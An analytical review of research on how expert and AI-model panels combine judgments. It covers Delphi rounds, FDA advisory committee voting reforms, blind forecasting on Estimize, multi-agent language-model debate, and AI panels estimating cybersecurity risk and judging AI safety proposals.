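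Earlier experiments fit the same account. Dalkey's holdouts helped their groups because they tended to be right. The reweighting resembles a secretary averaging first and updating afterwards, which gives more influence to whoever expected the evidence. Confidence is a poorer basis for reweighting than a record of predictions, because some studies that Gürçay and colleagues cite found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy. The link could be weaker still in a new field like AI safety, where experts have few chances to learn how good their judgment is.

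### Exchanging numbers and talking

Experiments have long disagreed about whether people should exchange only numbers, as in a basic Delphi, or talk freely. Becker and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the questions that experimenters happened to ask. They build on a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people revise by averaging their own estimate with other people's, and some people carry more weight than others. In a simple version with one influential member, the group's average after discussion is

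C × H + (1 − C) × L

H is the influential member's first estimate, L is the average of everyone else's, and C is the influential member's share of the weight.

Suppose five reviewers estimate how many days it will take someone to get past a new model's safeguards. They say 10, 20, 20, 30 and 120, which average 40. One of the reviewers who said 20 then does most of the talking, and that estimate ends up with 40% of the weight in the group's new average. The other four estimates average 45, so the new average is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 45 = 35. If the true answer is 25 days, the error has shrunk from 15 days to 10. If it is 60, the error has grown from 20 days to 25.

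Four of the five reviewers are below the average, so whoever dominates the conversation will probably pull the average down. That helps if the truth is also below the average. Becker and colleagues therefore predicted that discussion would tend to help when most members were on the same side of the average as the truth, and to hurt otherwise. A dominant member could also pull the group past the truth, but people in earlier experiments had rarely moved that far.

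They tested the prediction on 4,000 people in groups of 20, with each group answering one question. Half the groups chatted for three minutes. In the other half, members saw one another's estimates and revised their own over four rounds. Neither method had a clear overall effect. The average estimate improved in 54% of the chat groups and 45% of the numbers-only groups. But chat improved the average in 69% of the groups where most members' estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth, and in only 40% of the others. In the numbers-only groups, the majority's position made little difference.

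The older experiments that Becker and colleagues reanalyzed favored discussion, because most members had been on the right side in 63% of cases. The direct comparison in their new experiment is less clear. Chat did slightly better than exchanging numbers when the majority was on the right side, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable when it wasn't.

The results support the idea that the most talkative members sway the group. Groups improved more often if the person who sent the most messages had started on the same side of the group's average as the true answer, yet talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. In groups that exchanged only numbers, nobody could talk more than anyone else, but some people still revised their estimates less than others. These groups tended to improve when their more accurate members revised little and to get worse when those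 members revised a lot.

A panel can't use the majority rule to decide whether to hold a discussion, because it would have to know the truth first, but it can look for lopsided estimates. Suppose four reviewers put the probability of danger at 0.1 and one puts it at 0.8, for an average of 0.24. If the model is dangerous, four of the five reviewers would pull the panel the wrong way if they dominated the meeting. Becker and colleagues tested quantities rather than credences, so applying their result here is an extrapolation. It also ignores the possibility that the fifth reviewer has evidence strong enough to persuade the others. A chair who sees this pattern could ask the outlier to present their evidence before anyone else speaks.

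### Discussion before a vote

In the newest of these experiments, *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) asked 250 University of Pittsburgh students to judge whether 32 statements about politics and general knowledge were true. Each student first gave a private credence for each statement. Groups of five then voted, either immediately or after up to three minutes of online chat, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of the private credences leaned toward the correct answer and hard if fewer than 40% did.

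| Statements | Single votes correct, no chat | Majorities correct, no chat | Single votes correct, after chat | Majorities correct, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Chat made individual votes more accurate at every level of difficulty, but it made the majority less accurate on easy statements. Without chat, each person was right about easy statements 77% of the time and the majority of five was right 92% of the time, as expected if they voted independently. With chat, individual accuracy rose to 81%. An independent majority would then have been right 95% of the time, but the actual majority was right only 83% of the time. The members had come to make the same mistakes, so asking five of them was little better than asking one. On hard statements, where individuals are usually wrong, an independent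 majority is wrong even more often than one person, and chat doubled the majority's accuracy.

This seems to contradict Becker and colleagues, who found that discussion helped when the majority was on the right side. The difference comes from the pooling rule. Under majority voting, the larger side decides the verdict, so discussion can change the verdict only by reversing it, which makes a wrong verdict right or a right one wrong. When a group averages its judgments, the smaller side also influences the result, so discussion can improve it by moving the average closer to a majority that was already right.

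Discussion therefore helps a voting panel most on questions where members' first impressions are likely to mislead them. The panel usually can't tell which questions those are, but it can guess. Experts judging a familiar type of system with a long record probably have sound first impressions, and might do better to vote without meeting. A new kind of model behavior is a better subject for discussion. Across all statements, chat raised the share of correct majorities from 53% to 60%, so a panel that can't guess has some reason to talk, at least if its questions are as hard as those statements.

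### New evidence and dishonest members

In all these experiments the group combined its answers last, and none of the experimenters gave a group a pooled figure and then new evidence with which to revise it. Burdea and Woon came closest, by showing each student how the others had voted and then asking for a new credence. On hard statements without chat, seeing the votes lowered students' average credence in the right answer from 0.39 to 0.36. But the students received no new evidence about the statements, and the groups never reconsidered their verdicts.

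No experiment here therefore measures a gap like the one between 0.70 and 0.79 in the running case. A test would not be hard to design. Groups could give credences on many questions with known answers and then receive a clue with published error rates. In half the groups, each member would revise their credence before the experimenter averaged them. In the other half, the experimenter would average first and someone would then revise the average. The experiment would also test the theory's assumption that people apply the full likelihood ratio to a figure that none of them believes.

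These experiments also did not include members who were trying to mislead the rest. Becker and colleagues, Gürçay and colleagues, and Burdea and Woon all paid people for accuracy, so everyone had a reason to be honest. On a safety panel, a member with ties to a developer might want the group to be wrong. In a Delphi panel, such a member could give the same extreme figure in every round, and the anonymous summaries would hide who gave it, although one extreme figure hardly moves a median.

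## What the records of working panels show

Experimenters can assign groups to different procedures, but the groups' answers rarely matter outside the experiment. A few panels that make real decisions have kept records from before and after they changed their procedures. The most studied are the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which outside experts vote on whether new drugs and medical devices are safe and effective. Their votes don't bind the agency, but it usually follows them. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, the agency went against 16% of the votes between 2020 and 2024, and three of seven in 2025.

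### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until August 2007, committee members voted aloud one after another, and each could explain their vote before the next person voted. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a 1999 transcript in which the first member to vote on the painkiller Vioxx, which later left the market, said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Members now vote at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and explain their votes afterwards.

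The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains the change. The agency worried about "momentum", in which later voters follow earlier ones, perhaps without noticing, especially when the earlier votes are nearly unanimous. It also worried that comments during the voting could change how people understood the question, so that members would in effect answer different questions. It rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public to know what each expert thought. It asked chairs to draw out every member's concerns before the vote and to have the names and votes read aloud afterwards.

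Since the reform, members still hear the same presentations and each other's arguments before they vote, but they can no longer revise their judgments in response to each other's votes.

Unanimous votes became much rarer when members switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. In Newham and Midjord's data, which cover 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014, the share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from 48% to 29%. This drop alone doesn't prove that members had been herding. Experts who have read the same trial results have good reason to agree, and the committees may have faced easier questions in the earlier years.

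### Separating herding from honest agreement

Newham and Midjord use a statistical model to separate the two. In the model, each question has a right answer, and all members start with the same prior. Each member then forms a private, possibly misleading impression of the evidence and votes yes if their credence is above a personal standard of proof. "Expressive" members use only the prior and their own impression. "Herd types" also update on the earlier votes. A herd vote is one that a herd type would have cast the other way without seeing the earlier votes.

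The estimates put the chance of a misleading impression at 20% and the average standard of proof at 0.58. Suppose a herd type starts at even odds on whether a drug deserves approval, and her own impression lowers her credence to 0.4. Alone, she would vote no. But the first voter votes yes. If that vote follows an impression that is right 80% of the time, it is four times as likely when the drug deserves approval as when it doesn't. Her odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3, a credence of 0.73, and she votes yes. If her own impression had lowered her credence to 0.1, the same vote would have raised it only to 0.31, and she would still have voted no.

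The 2007 reform makes it possible to estimate how many members behave like this. Members can't herd in a simultaneous vote, so those votes show how often they agree because of the evidence alone and how cautious different kinds of members are. The exact order of the earlier, sequential votes then shows how much more closely members followed those who voted before them than the evidence would explain.

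Newham and Midjord estimate that 48% of members were herd types, willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, because a herd type changes their vote only when the earlier votes conflict with their own impression and outweigh it. Temporary members were more likely to be herd types than regular members (55% against 38%). Outside specialists who join an AI review panel for a single case might also be more likely to herd.

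Even this small share of herd votes makes unanimity much less informative. In simulations that start from even odds, 25% of sequential votes were unanimous, compared with 9% of simultaneous votes. Most of the unanimous sequential verdicts would therefore have contained at least one dissent if members had voted simultaneously. This matters because authorities take unanimity seriously. Chan and Markou report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* that the FDA followed 97.4% of its committees' unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of their majority ones.

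Newham and Midjord also conclude that voting simultaneously is more accurate. They calculated how often an observer who updated on every vote would reach the right answer if their model were true, but they didn't compare the votes with what later happened to the drugs. Voting in turn did particularly badly when members' impressions were unreliable, or when herd types wrongly assumed that everyone before them had voted independently. The model leaves out discussion, but members of real committees spend most of a day talking before they vote, and the reform may have changed what they talk about.

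### How the ballot changes the discussion

Chan and Markou studied transcripts of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016. They reasoned that a member who will hear others' votes and explanations before voting can wait for that information, while a member who must vote at the same time as everyone else has to ask for it during the discussion.

Discussions ranged more widely after the reform, as measured by software that calculated how far apart in meaning the words in each transcript were. Members also directed more of their questions to one another (9.9% of all questions, up from 8.0%), and speaking time became more equal.

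Broader discussions were in turn associated with fewer unanimous votes. Chan and Markou attribute just over half of the drop in unanimity to broader discussion, and the remaining effect of the voting rule was not statistically significant. The estimate of that share is less certain than the drop itself, because a drug that divides experts will probably produce both a broader discussion and a split vote. But if it is roughly right, some of the agreement attributed to herding in Newham and Midjord's model may have come from narrower discussions.

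Chan and Markou then checked what happened to drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a recommendation as a mistake if the drug later left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective, or if the FDA later required a boxed warning, its most serious safety label.

| What happened after approval | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
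| Drug without a boxed warning received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug with a boxed warning received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the reform and 67% before it, so they had not simply become more cautious. However, drugs approved later have had less time for safety problems to appear. In an analysis that adjusts for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant, and the estimate for stronger warnings suggested an increase. The figures for withdrawals are based on just 11 drugs.

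All FDA committees changed their voting at once, so there was no comparison group. The agency was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around that time. Chan and Markou's main findings held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the reform and when they compared meetings with the same chair. These checks make a slow trend an unlikely explanation for the change in discussion, but they can't rule out that another reform in the same year caused it.

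The drug outcomes also reveal only one kind of mistake. Patients never take a drug that the FDA wrongly rejects, so no record shows that it would have been safe. A panel that decides whether to release AI models would have the same gap in its records. It could count the released models that caused harm, but not the blocked models that would have been harmless.

Chan and Markou advise committees to share information but hold back their judgments until the vote. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) supports the advice to share information. It studies 803 questions from FDA meetings between 2007 and 2020. In its model, each answer that a company or FDA presenter gives the committee is public evidence. Every member updates on it, and the committee then decides whether to keep asking or to vote. In simulations, cutting the time for questions usually made recommendations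 much less accurate.

In the same study, Canen and Iaryczower estimate that seven of the 15 committees make the right recommendation more than 80% of the time, and four do so less than half the time. These figures also come from a model, since nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions. Canen and Iaryczower attribute the poor results almost entirely to members' preferences, such as a strong reluctance to reject a product, rather than to poor information. Changing the order of updating and voting would probably do little to help a committee with such preferences.

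### The order of speaking

Panel members who vote simultaneously can't see each other's votes, but they still discuss the evidence one at a time. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee (2013) examined meetings of one FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005 that ended in a split vote. Seating determined speaking order, and members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously.

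Simple herding would not produce this, because late voters who copied the others would join the majority. Early speakers may decide which issues the panel concentrates on, so that a majority forms around their concerns before the last members have raised theirs. Chairs may also seat likely dissenters at the end, although Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and members' education or regular status. The evidence on simultaneous votes is fairly weak (P = 0.045), comes from a single panel and predates the 2007 reform, but it is still a reason to doubt that a simultaneous ballot removes every effect of order. In MIT News' *New paper examines how seating of FDA advisory committee members might impact their votes*, Broniatowski says that someone has to speak first and will probably have some influence.

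Speaking a lot is different from speaking early. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted the words that voting members spoke in 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016. Members who spoke more were more likely to dissent or abstain. In laboratory chats, talkative members tended to pull the group towards their own estimates, but the talkative experts on these panels often failed to persuade their colleagues. They may have spoken more because they disagreed.

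In the same records, 43 of the 136 members who doubted either a device's safety or its effectiveness, but not both, still voted for approval. Anyone who later has to update the verdict may not be able to tell from the votes alone that members had these doubts.

### Forecasts that turn out right or wrong

Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings. It averages its users' forecasts into a consensus, which can be checked against the earnings the company later reports. About a third of the users Da and Huang studied in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019) were financial professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in technology.

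Users could open a page showing everyone's forecasts and the current consensus, and the site recorded who had looked. Individual forecasts by people who had looked were more accurate, but in 59% of cases the average of their forecasts was less accurate than the average from people who had not looked. This comparison could be misleading because people who know little about a company may be more likely to look.

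In 2015, Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with the site. For randomly chosen stocks, they hid the other forecasts and the Estimize consensus from randomly chosen users. These "blind" users could still see the company's past earnings and the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see everything. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to blind forecasts would occur about 2% of the time.

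As in some of the experiments on discussion, seeing other people's answers improved the individual forecasts but made their average worse. Da and Huang express the relationship as

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents per share, and two forecasters would predict 90 and 108 on their own. If they first see a consensus of 94 and each moves halfway towards it, they predict 92 and 101, and both predictions include part of the earlier forecasters' error. The average squared error of the individual forecasts falls from 82 to 32.5, but diversity falls further, from 81 to 20.25, so the squared error of their mean rises from 1 to 12.25.

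In a pilot with 13 stocks, the blind users submitted their forecasts, saw everyone else's, and could then revise their own immediately. This closely resembles a Delphi round in which members exchange only numbers. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate for ten stocks, the average after revision was more accurate for two, and the two tied on one. But for nine of those ten stocks the difference was half a cent or less, while for one of the other two the revised average was about three cents more accurate. The total error across all 13 stocks was almost exactly the same for both averages. The pilot therefore suggests that blind forecasting usually gives a slightly better consensus, but does not settle whether it reduces the average error.

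Convinced by the experiments, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users in November 2015 until they had made their own. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the switch. This is a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, but measuring against Wall Street adjusts for quarters in which all forecasts were unusually good or bad. The gain was smaller for stocks with more than 30 forecasts.

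The users whose forecasts attracted the most views were no more accurate than others, but the consensus tended to move in their direction. Overconfidence could help, because users who gave their own information too much weight kept it from being lost in the consensus. The simulated coin-tossers likewise did better when they overreacted to their own tosses. A panel of AI evaluators that showed a running average to members who had not yet answered would risk repeating the early members' mistakes.

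### Shared files and private knowledge

These records come from panels with very different amounts of private evidence. FDA committee members all receive the same briefing documents and presentations, so each loses little by not seeing the others' votes. How much they know privately is uncertain. Newham and Midjord assume that every member has a private impression and that nobody discusses it, while Canen and Iaryczower assume that all information is public. Both models fit votes from FDA committees, partly from the same years.

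Estimize users probably had more private information, since some may have worked for the companies or bought their products. But they saw one another's estimates without the reasons behind them. The experiment is therefore evidence against showing people a consensus before they answer, but it provides little evidence on whether to let them explain what they know.

Hiding judgments could worsen a panel's decisions when a few members hold most of the evidence. On the EU's scientific panel, if the three members who had read a company's confidential documents voted first and all supported an alert, the other 57 might be right to follow them. Da and Huang acknowledge that herding can improve a group's answer when someone with very precise information speaks early. With a simultaneous ballot, the 57 would have to learn the three members' conclusions during the discussion, as far as the confidentiality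 rules allowed.

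## Experiments with panels of AI models

Panels of AI models are much easier to experiment on than committees, because a researcher can put the same questions to the same models many times, with and without discussion. The usual form of discussion is multi-agent debate, in which several models, often copies of the same one, first answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After one or more rounds, a majority vote decides the panel's answer. Unlike models in debates before a judge, these models aren't assigned sides to defend.

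A panel that votes on its first answers skips the discussion, which takes the most computation. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested what discussion adds by giving seven sets of questions to panels of five copies of a small language model. The questions covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and people's preferences between chatbot replies. The table shows average accuracy when every copy read every other copy's answers.

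| Model | One copy alone | Vote on first answers | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 77% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 72% | 69% | 68% |

Voting without discussion did best for both models, and longer discussions did worse than short ones. Two rounds of discussion cut the Qwen panel's accuracy on arithmetic from 99% to 76%. That drop accounts for all of Qwen's deficit after two rounds, since its accuracy on the other six sets averaged about 73% with or without discussion. Llama's panels did about two and a half points worse after discussion even when arithmetic was excluded.

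Voting and discussion produced more similar results with stronger models. With three copies of GPT-4, their scores differed by no more than two points on each of four sets of questions.

Choi and colleagues trace part of discussion's advantage over voting in earlier studies to the software that picked out each model's final answer from its text. On school mathematics, discussion scored 75% and voting 67% with an older extraction method. When the models had to write their answers in a fixed format, discussion scored 89% and voting 94%.

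### Why an agent's expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent each agent's belief as a set of counts, as if it had already seen some answers to the question. Suppose an agent has 10 counts, 6 of them on the right answer. It will give the right answer with probability 0.6. It now reads the answers of four peers, each of which is also right with probability 0.6, and adds one count for each answer. On average, 2.4 of the four new counts go to the right answer, so its expected belief is

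(6 + 2.4) / (10 + 4) = 8.4 / 14 = 0.6

The numbers chosen make no difference. If an agent has S counts and a share p of them is on the right answer, and it reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected belief is

(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

In any one discussion, the belief will probably move. If all four peers are right, it rises to 10/14, or 0.71, and if all four are wrong, it falls to 6/14, or 0.43. The rises and falls cancel out on average in this and every later round, which makes the belief a martingale. In the original version, the agent also counts its own last answer, which gives (6 + 3) / 15, again 0.6.

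Voting can be more accurate than the individual agents because only a majority of them needs to be right. If five independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when the agents are usually wrong. If each is right with probability 0.45, the majority is right only 41% of the time.

The discussing agents also vote at the end, but by then they have all read the same answers, so an unlucky first round misleads them all at once. In the example with 10 counts each, one round of discussion lowers the chance of a correct majority from 68.3% to 67.5%. If the agents begin with weaker opinions, worth one count instead of ten, it falls to 65%. Each agent's expected belief remains 0.6 throughout. The model therefore predicts that discussion will slightly harm a panel whose members are usually right.

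### What the proof assumes

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail if each agent reads only its neighbors in a line or a ring. If the agents differ but all read one another and hold the same number of counts, individual beliefs can drift, but the group's average belief stays the same in expectation.

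A more important assumption is that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, since the agents in the model count answers and ignore the reasons for them. This assumption would not fit the people at French science festivals, where anyone who had solved a logic puzzle could prove the answer to a neighbor.

To test whether real language models behave like the agents in the proof, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents during discussion and found it mostly flat. On one set of common-sense questions, the average for Qwen's agents went from 82% in the first round to 83% in the fifth, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%.

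These records also seem to begin after the agents had read one another's answers once. Single copies of Qwen answered 81% of the arithmetic questions correctly, but the agents in the discussions averaged 54% in the first recorded round. The first exchange apparently lowered accuracy much more than a constant expected belief allows, possibly because small models copy mistakes more readily than they correct them. The theorem shows why discussion can fail to help, but it doesn't fully describe the experimental results.

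Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing right answers, to measure how much discussion could then achieve. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68% instead of 50%. This method requires the answer key, so they also tried using the majority's answer as a substitute. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority's, and in another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both versions improved discussion on average, but neither did better than a simple vote on the first answers.

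### Confidence and diversity

Discussion can move a panel toward the right answer, without anyone supplying that answer, if the members' confidence is a reliable guide. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change the model so that agents give more weight to more confident answers. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises from round to round, provided that confident answers are more often right than hesitant ones.

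In the example with 6 counts out of 10, suppose the peers are more confident when they are right, so that a right answer adds two counts and a wrong one adds one. The agent's expected belief in the right answer then rises from 0.60 to about 0.65 in a single round. If the peers are instead more confident when they are wrong, and the weights are reversed, it falls to about 0.54. Similarly, human teams gained from discussion when their better-informed members were also the more confident ones.

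Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to judge their confidence better. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The training rewarded correct answers and scores that matched the agent's accuracy. Each agent saw the others' scores before it revised its answer, so it could also learn how much weight to give them.

Zhu and colleagues' second change was to make the first answers more varied. Ordinary panels of copies often start with nearly identical answers, and if all five are wrong, no copy has a right answer for the others to adopt. They therefore generated ten answers to each question and started the discussion with five that differed as much as possible. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. This improves only the starting position, and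 the expected belief still stays constant during the discussion. Their proof that the change helps also assumes that discussions with more distinct first answers succeed at least as often as others.

Panels that combined both changes beat a simple majority vote by 0.2 to 7.1 points in all 16 comparisons, which covered two small models and eight sets of questions. Part of the gain could come from the training, because the voting panels used models that hadn't received it. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained other agents to pick the best answer without rewarding them for accurate confidence scores. Those agents did worse in 15 of the 16 comparisons when both kinds of panel started with diverse answers, so the confidence scores probably helped.

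A panel could use this method only if it can check that its members are right more often when they are more confident. Confidence trained on school mathematics may not carry over to judging whether a model is dangerous. Zhu and colleagues' results on two sets of questions kept out of the training are some evidence that it can, but those were also exam questions with known answers.

### When the minority is right

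*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel made up of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered 1,754 questions alone, and then the three discussed each question for two rounds. Their final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those (about 26%). On one set of common-sense questions, the minority was right in 47% of the splits.

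The majority vote was right on 74% of all the questions. A rule that always chose the right side of a split would have reached 84%. On the remaining 16%, either the models agreed on a wrong answer or neither side of the split was right, so no method of settling the splits could have helped.

Siding with the minority every time would have lowered the panel's accuracy by 19 points. Having a stronger model read the discussion and decide also made the panel less accurate than following the majority. GPT-4o, in that role, overturned the majority 164 times and was right in 70 of those cases and wrong in 94.

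They had more success with a small statistical classifier based mainly on how the models had behaved. Its most useful inputs included how often models had endorsed the majority's reasoning and the minority's. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised the panel's accuracy by 1.7 points. That figure may be somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose the best threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they used to score the classifier. With one threshold for all the questions, the gain was 1.1 points.

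The classifier needs a record of which models changed their answers and when. The final vote alone doesn't show whether the majority reached its view independently or formed when a model switched to agree with the others.

### Shared mistakes

He and colleagues attribute the arbiter's poor performance to mistakes that language models share because they learned from similar text. Their experiment can't separate these shared mistakes from conformity, because they counted the splits after the models had talked. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures shared error more directly, and found that nine models together were worth only about two independent votes.

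By the formula for averaging correlated errors, nine judges are worth two independent ones if their errors have a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more judges would never make the panel worth more than about 2.3 independent judges.

Correlation weakens majority voting in much the same way. Suppose five judges are each right 60% of the time. In 44% of cases they all give the same answer, and in the rest they answer independently. Their majority is right 65% of the time, compared with 68% for five fully independent judges. The panel loses almost half of its advantage over a single judge before the judges confer.

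Keeping the judges apart doesn't remove the mistakes they already share. Choosing different models can help if their mistakes differ, but models from different companies may still make the same ones. An organizer has to measure how often the models are wrong about the same cases.

### Delphi with language models

Majority votes suit questions with a short list of answers. To estimate quantities such as the probability of a successful cyberattack, *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapts the Delphi method to language models. Its panels usually have five members, all running on the same model but with different personas, such as a malware analyst, a threat intelligence specialist and a compliance officer. The rounds follow the usual Delphi pattern, except that a language model also acts as mediator. Each member gives reasons and a plausible range with its estimate, and the mediator's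 anonymous summary includes the main arguments for higher and lower values.

The true probability of most such attacks is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on related quantities they could check, the success rates of AI agents on three published sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the mean of the other results was off by 12 to 20 points.

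The panels' accuracy depended heavily on being given the names of the agents and tasks. When the experimenters removed these names, the correlation between estimates and results fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three sets. Lorenz and Fritz count this in the method's favor, because reliable estimators should lose accuracy when they lose relevant evidence. The drop also suggests that the panels relied on prior information about the named agents, which would be less useful for a new kind of system.

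These accuracy tests are good evidence that a group of language models can estimate such quantities. But they used only one round of estimates, so they provide no evidence that the feedback rounds make the estimates more accurate.

### Human panels on AI and cybercrime

For judgments without a known answer, Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human experts who had made two rounds of estimates. *Mapping AI benchmark data to quantitative risk estimates through expert elicitation* (2025), by Murray and colleagues, asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with the help of a language model. The experts assumed a 25% chance of success without AI. To convey how capable the model was, the organizers showed them the hardest hacking task it could solve. There were five such tasks, from easy to very difficult.

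Murray and colleagues had two separate panels of experts answer the same questions, and the panels' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. This gap is large enough that a regulator who received an estimate of 50% from the first panel might have received about 33% from the second. No one could have detected the gap from the agreement within either panel, whether it came from the choice of experts or from their exchanges.

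The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the higher human panel by 5 points on average, and the Opus panel by 12.8. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with experts as supporting evidence rather than proof. This support is fairly weak here, because a panel that closely matches one group of experts must disagree with the other.

*Toward quantitative modeling of cybersecurity risks due to AI misuse* (2025), by Barrett and colleagues, asked experts to estimate ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Panels of AI models came close to the experts' medians on probabilities but diverged from them on counts, such as the number of attackers.

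The AI panels also gave a much lower figure for ransom payments than the humans did. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was about the second figure, but according to their written reasons, four of the five members in each AI panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. Two models from different companies had misread the question in the same way, and the feedback round didn't correct either panel. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

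A secretary who had received only the numbers might have taken the agreement between the two AI panels as confirmation.

### What feedback does to disagreement

On the questions from Barrett and colleagues, Lorenz and Fritz measured how much estimates differed before and after feedback.

| Average difference between estimates | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
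| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Feedback removed about four fifths of the disagreement between personas but hardly any of the disagreement between models. An authority that saw only the final GPT-5.1 estimates would have seen five apparent experts agree to within about half a point. An Opus panel with the same personas and evidence would have been more than four points away.

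Each panel ran on one model and received feedback only from its own members. Neither model saw the other's arguments, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a mixed panel. Each panel converged on its own figure, but that convergence was little indication of how far the figure might be from the truth.

Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. Among Dalkey's students, a given amount of agreement was likewise less informative after feedback than before it. Even the first-round spread is only a rough guide, because the 2.4-point difference between personas is half the difference between models and a small fraction of the 16.6-point difference between the two human panels in the malware study.

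Giving panelists different personas adds little diversity. In the malware study, replacing all five specialists with five identical forecasters changed the panel's estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. An organizer who wants independent opinions would do better to use different models and record every first estimate before the mediator sends anything out.

AI panels also make it easier to take account of evidence that arrives after a panel has given its judgment. A human committee has to meet again or let someone revise its combined figure, but an AI panel can be run again with the new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz used AI models to repeat a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, then reran it with observations from after 2018 added to the briefing. The GPT-5.1 panel's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

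Rerunning the panel with the new evidence updates the individual estimates before aggregating them, without reconvening anyone, and the members aren't anchored to their earlier answers. Nobody can yet check whether the new estimates are better. Language models' answers also vary between runs, so an organizer should run the panel several times with and without the new evidence before attributing the whole change to it. Discarding the old estimates would also erase the panel's record of which models had predicted the evidence.

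### When the judges are close to chance

All of these procedures assume that the individual judges have some ability. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge research on AI safety. They showed the models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair an experienced safety researcher had preferred. Other researchers agreed with those preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

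If independent judges are each right half the time, their majority is also right half the time, however many vote. If each is right 45% of the time, adding judges makes the panel worse. A majority of five is right 41% of the time, and a majority of 25 only about 31%. Five judges as good as Fable 5 would reach 68% if their errors were independent, but five copies of Fable 5 would probably fall well short of that. Baig and colleagues found that models tend to give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it, and copies would share that bias.

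Errors caused by the order of options are easier to remove. Swapping the order in which a model saw two proposals changed its stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders. A panel that asks models to compare options should do the same, or its verdict could depend on which option the organizer listed first.

The comparison with people is not quite even, because the models worked alone while the researchers discussed the proposals. Each proposal was rated separately by four of the ten researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion.

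It is less clear that discussion caused the improvement in the researchers' judgments. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been in the same conversation.

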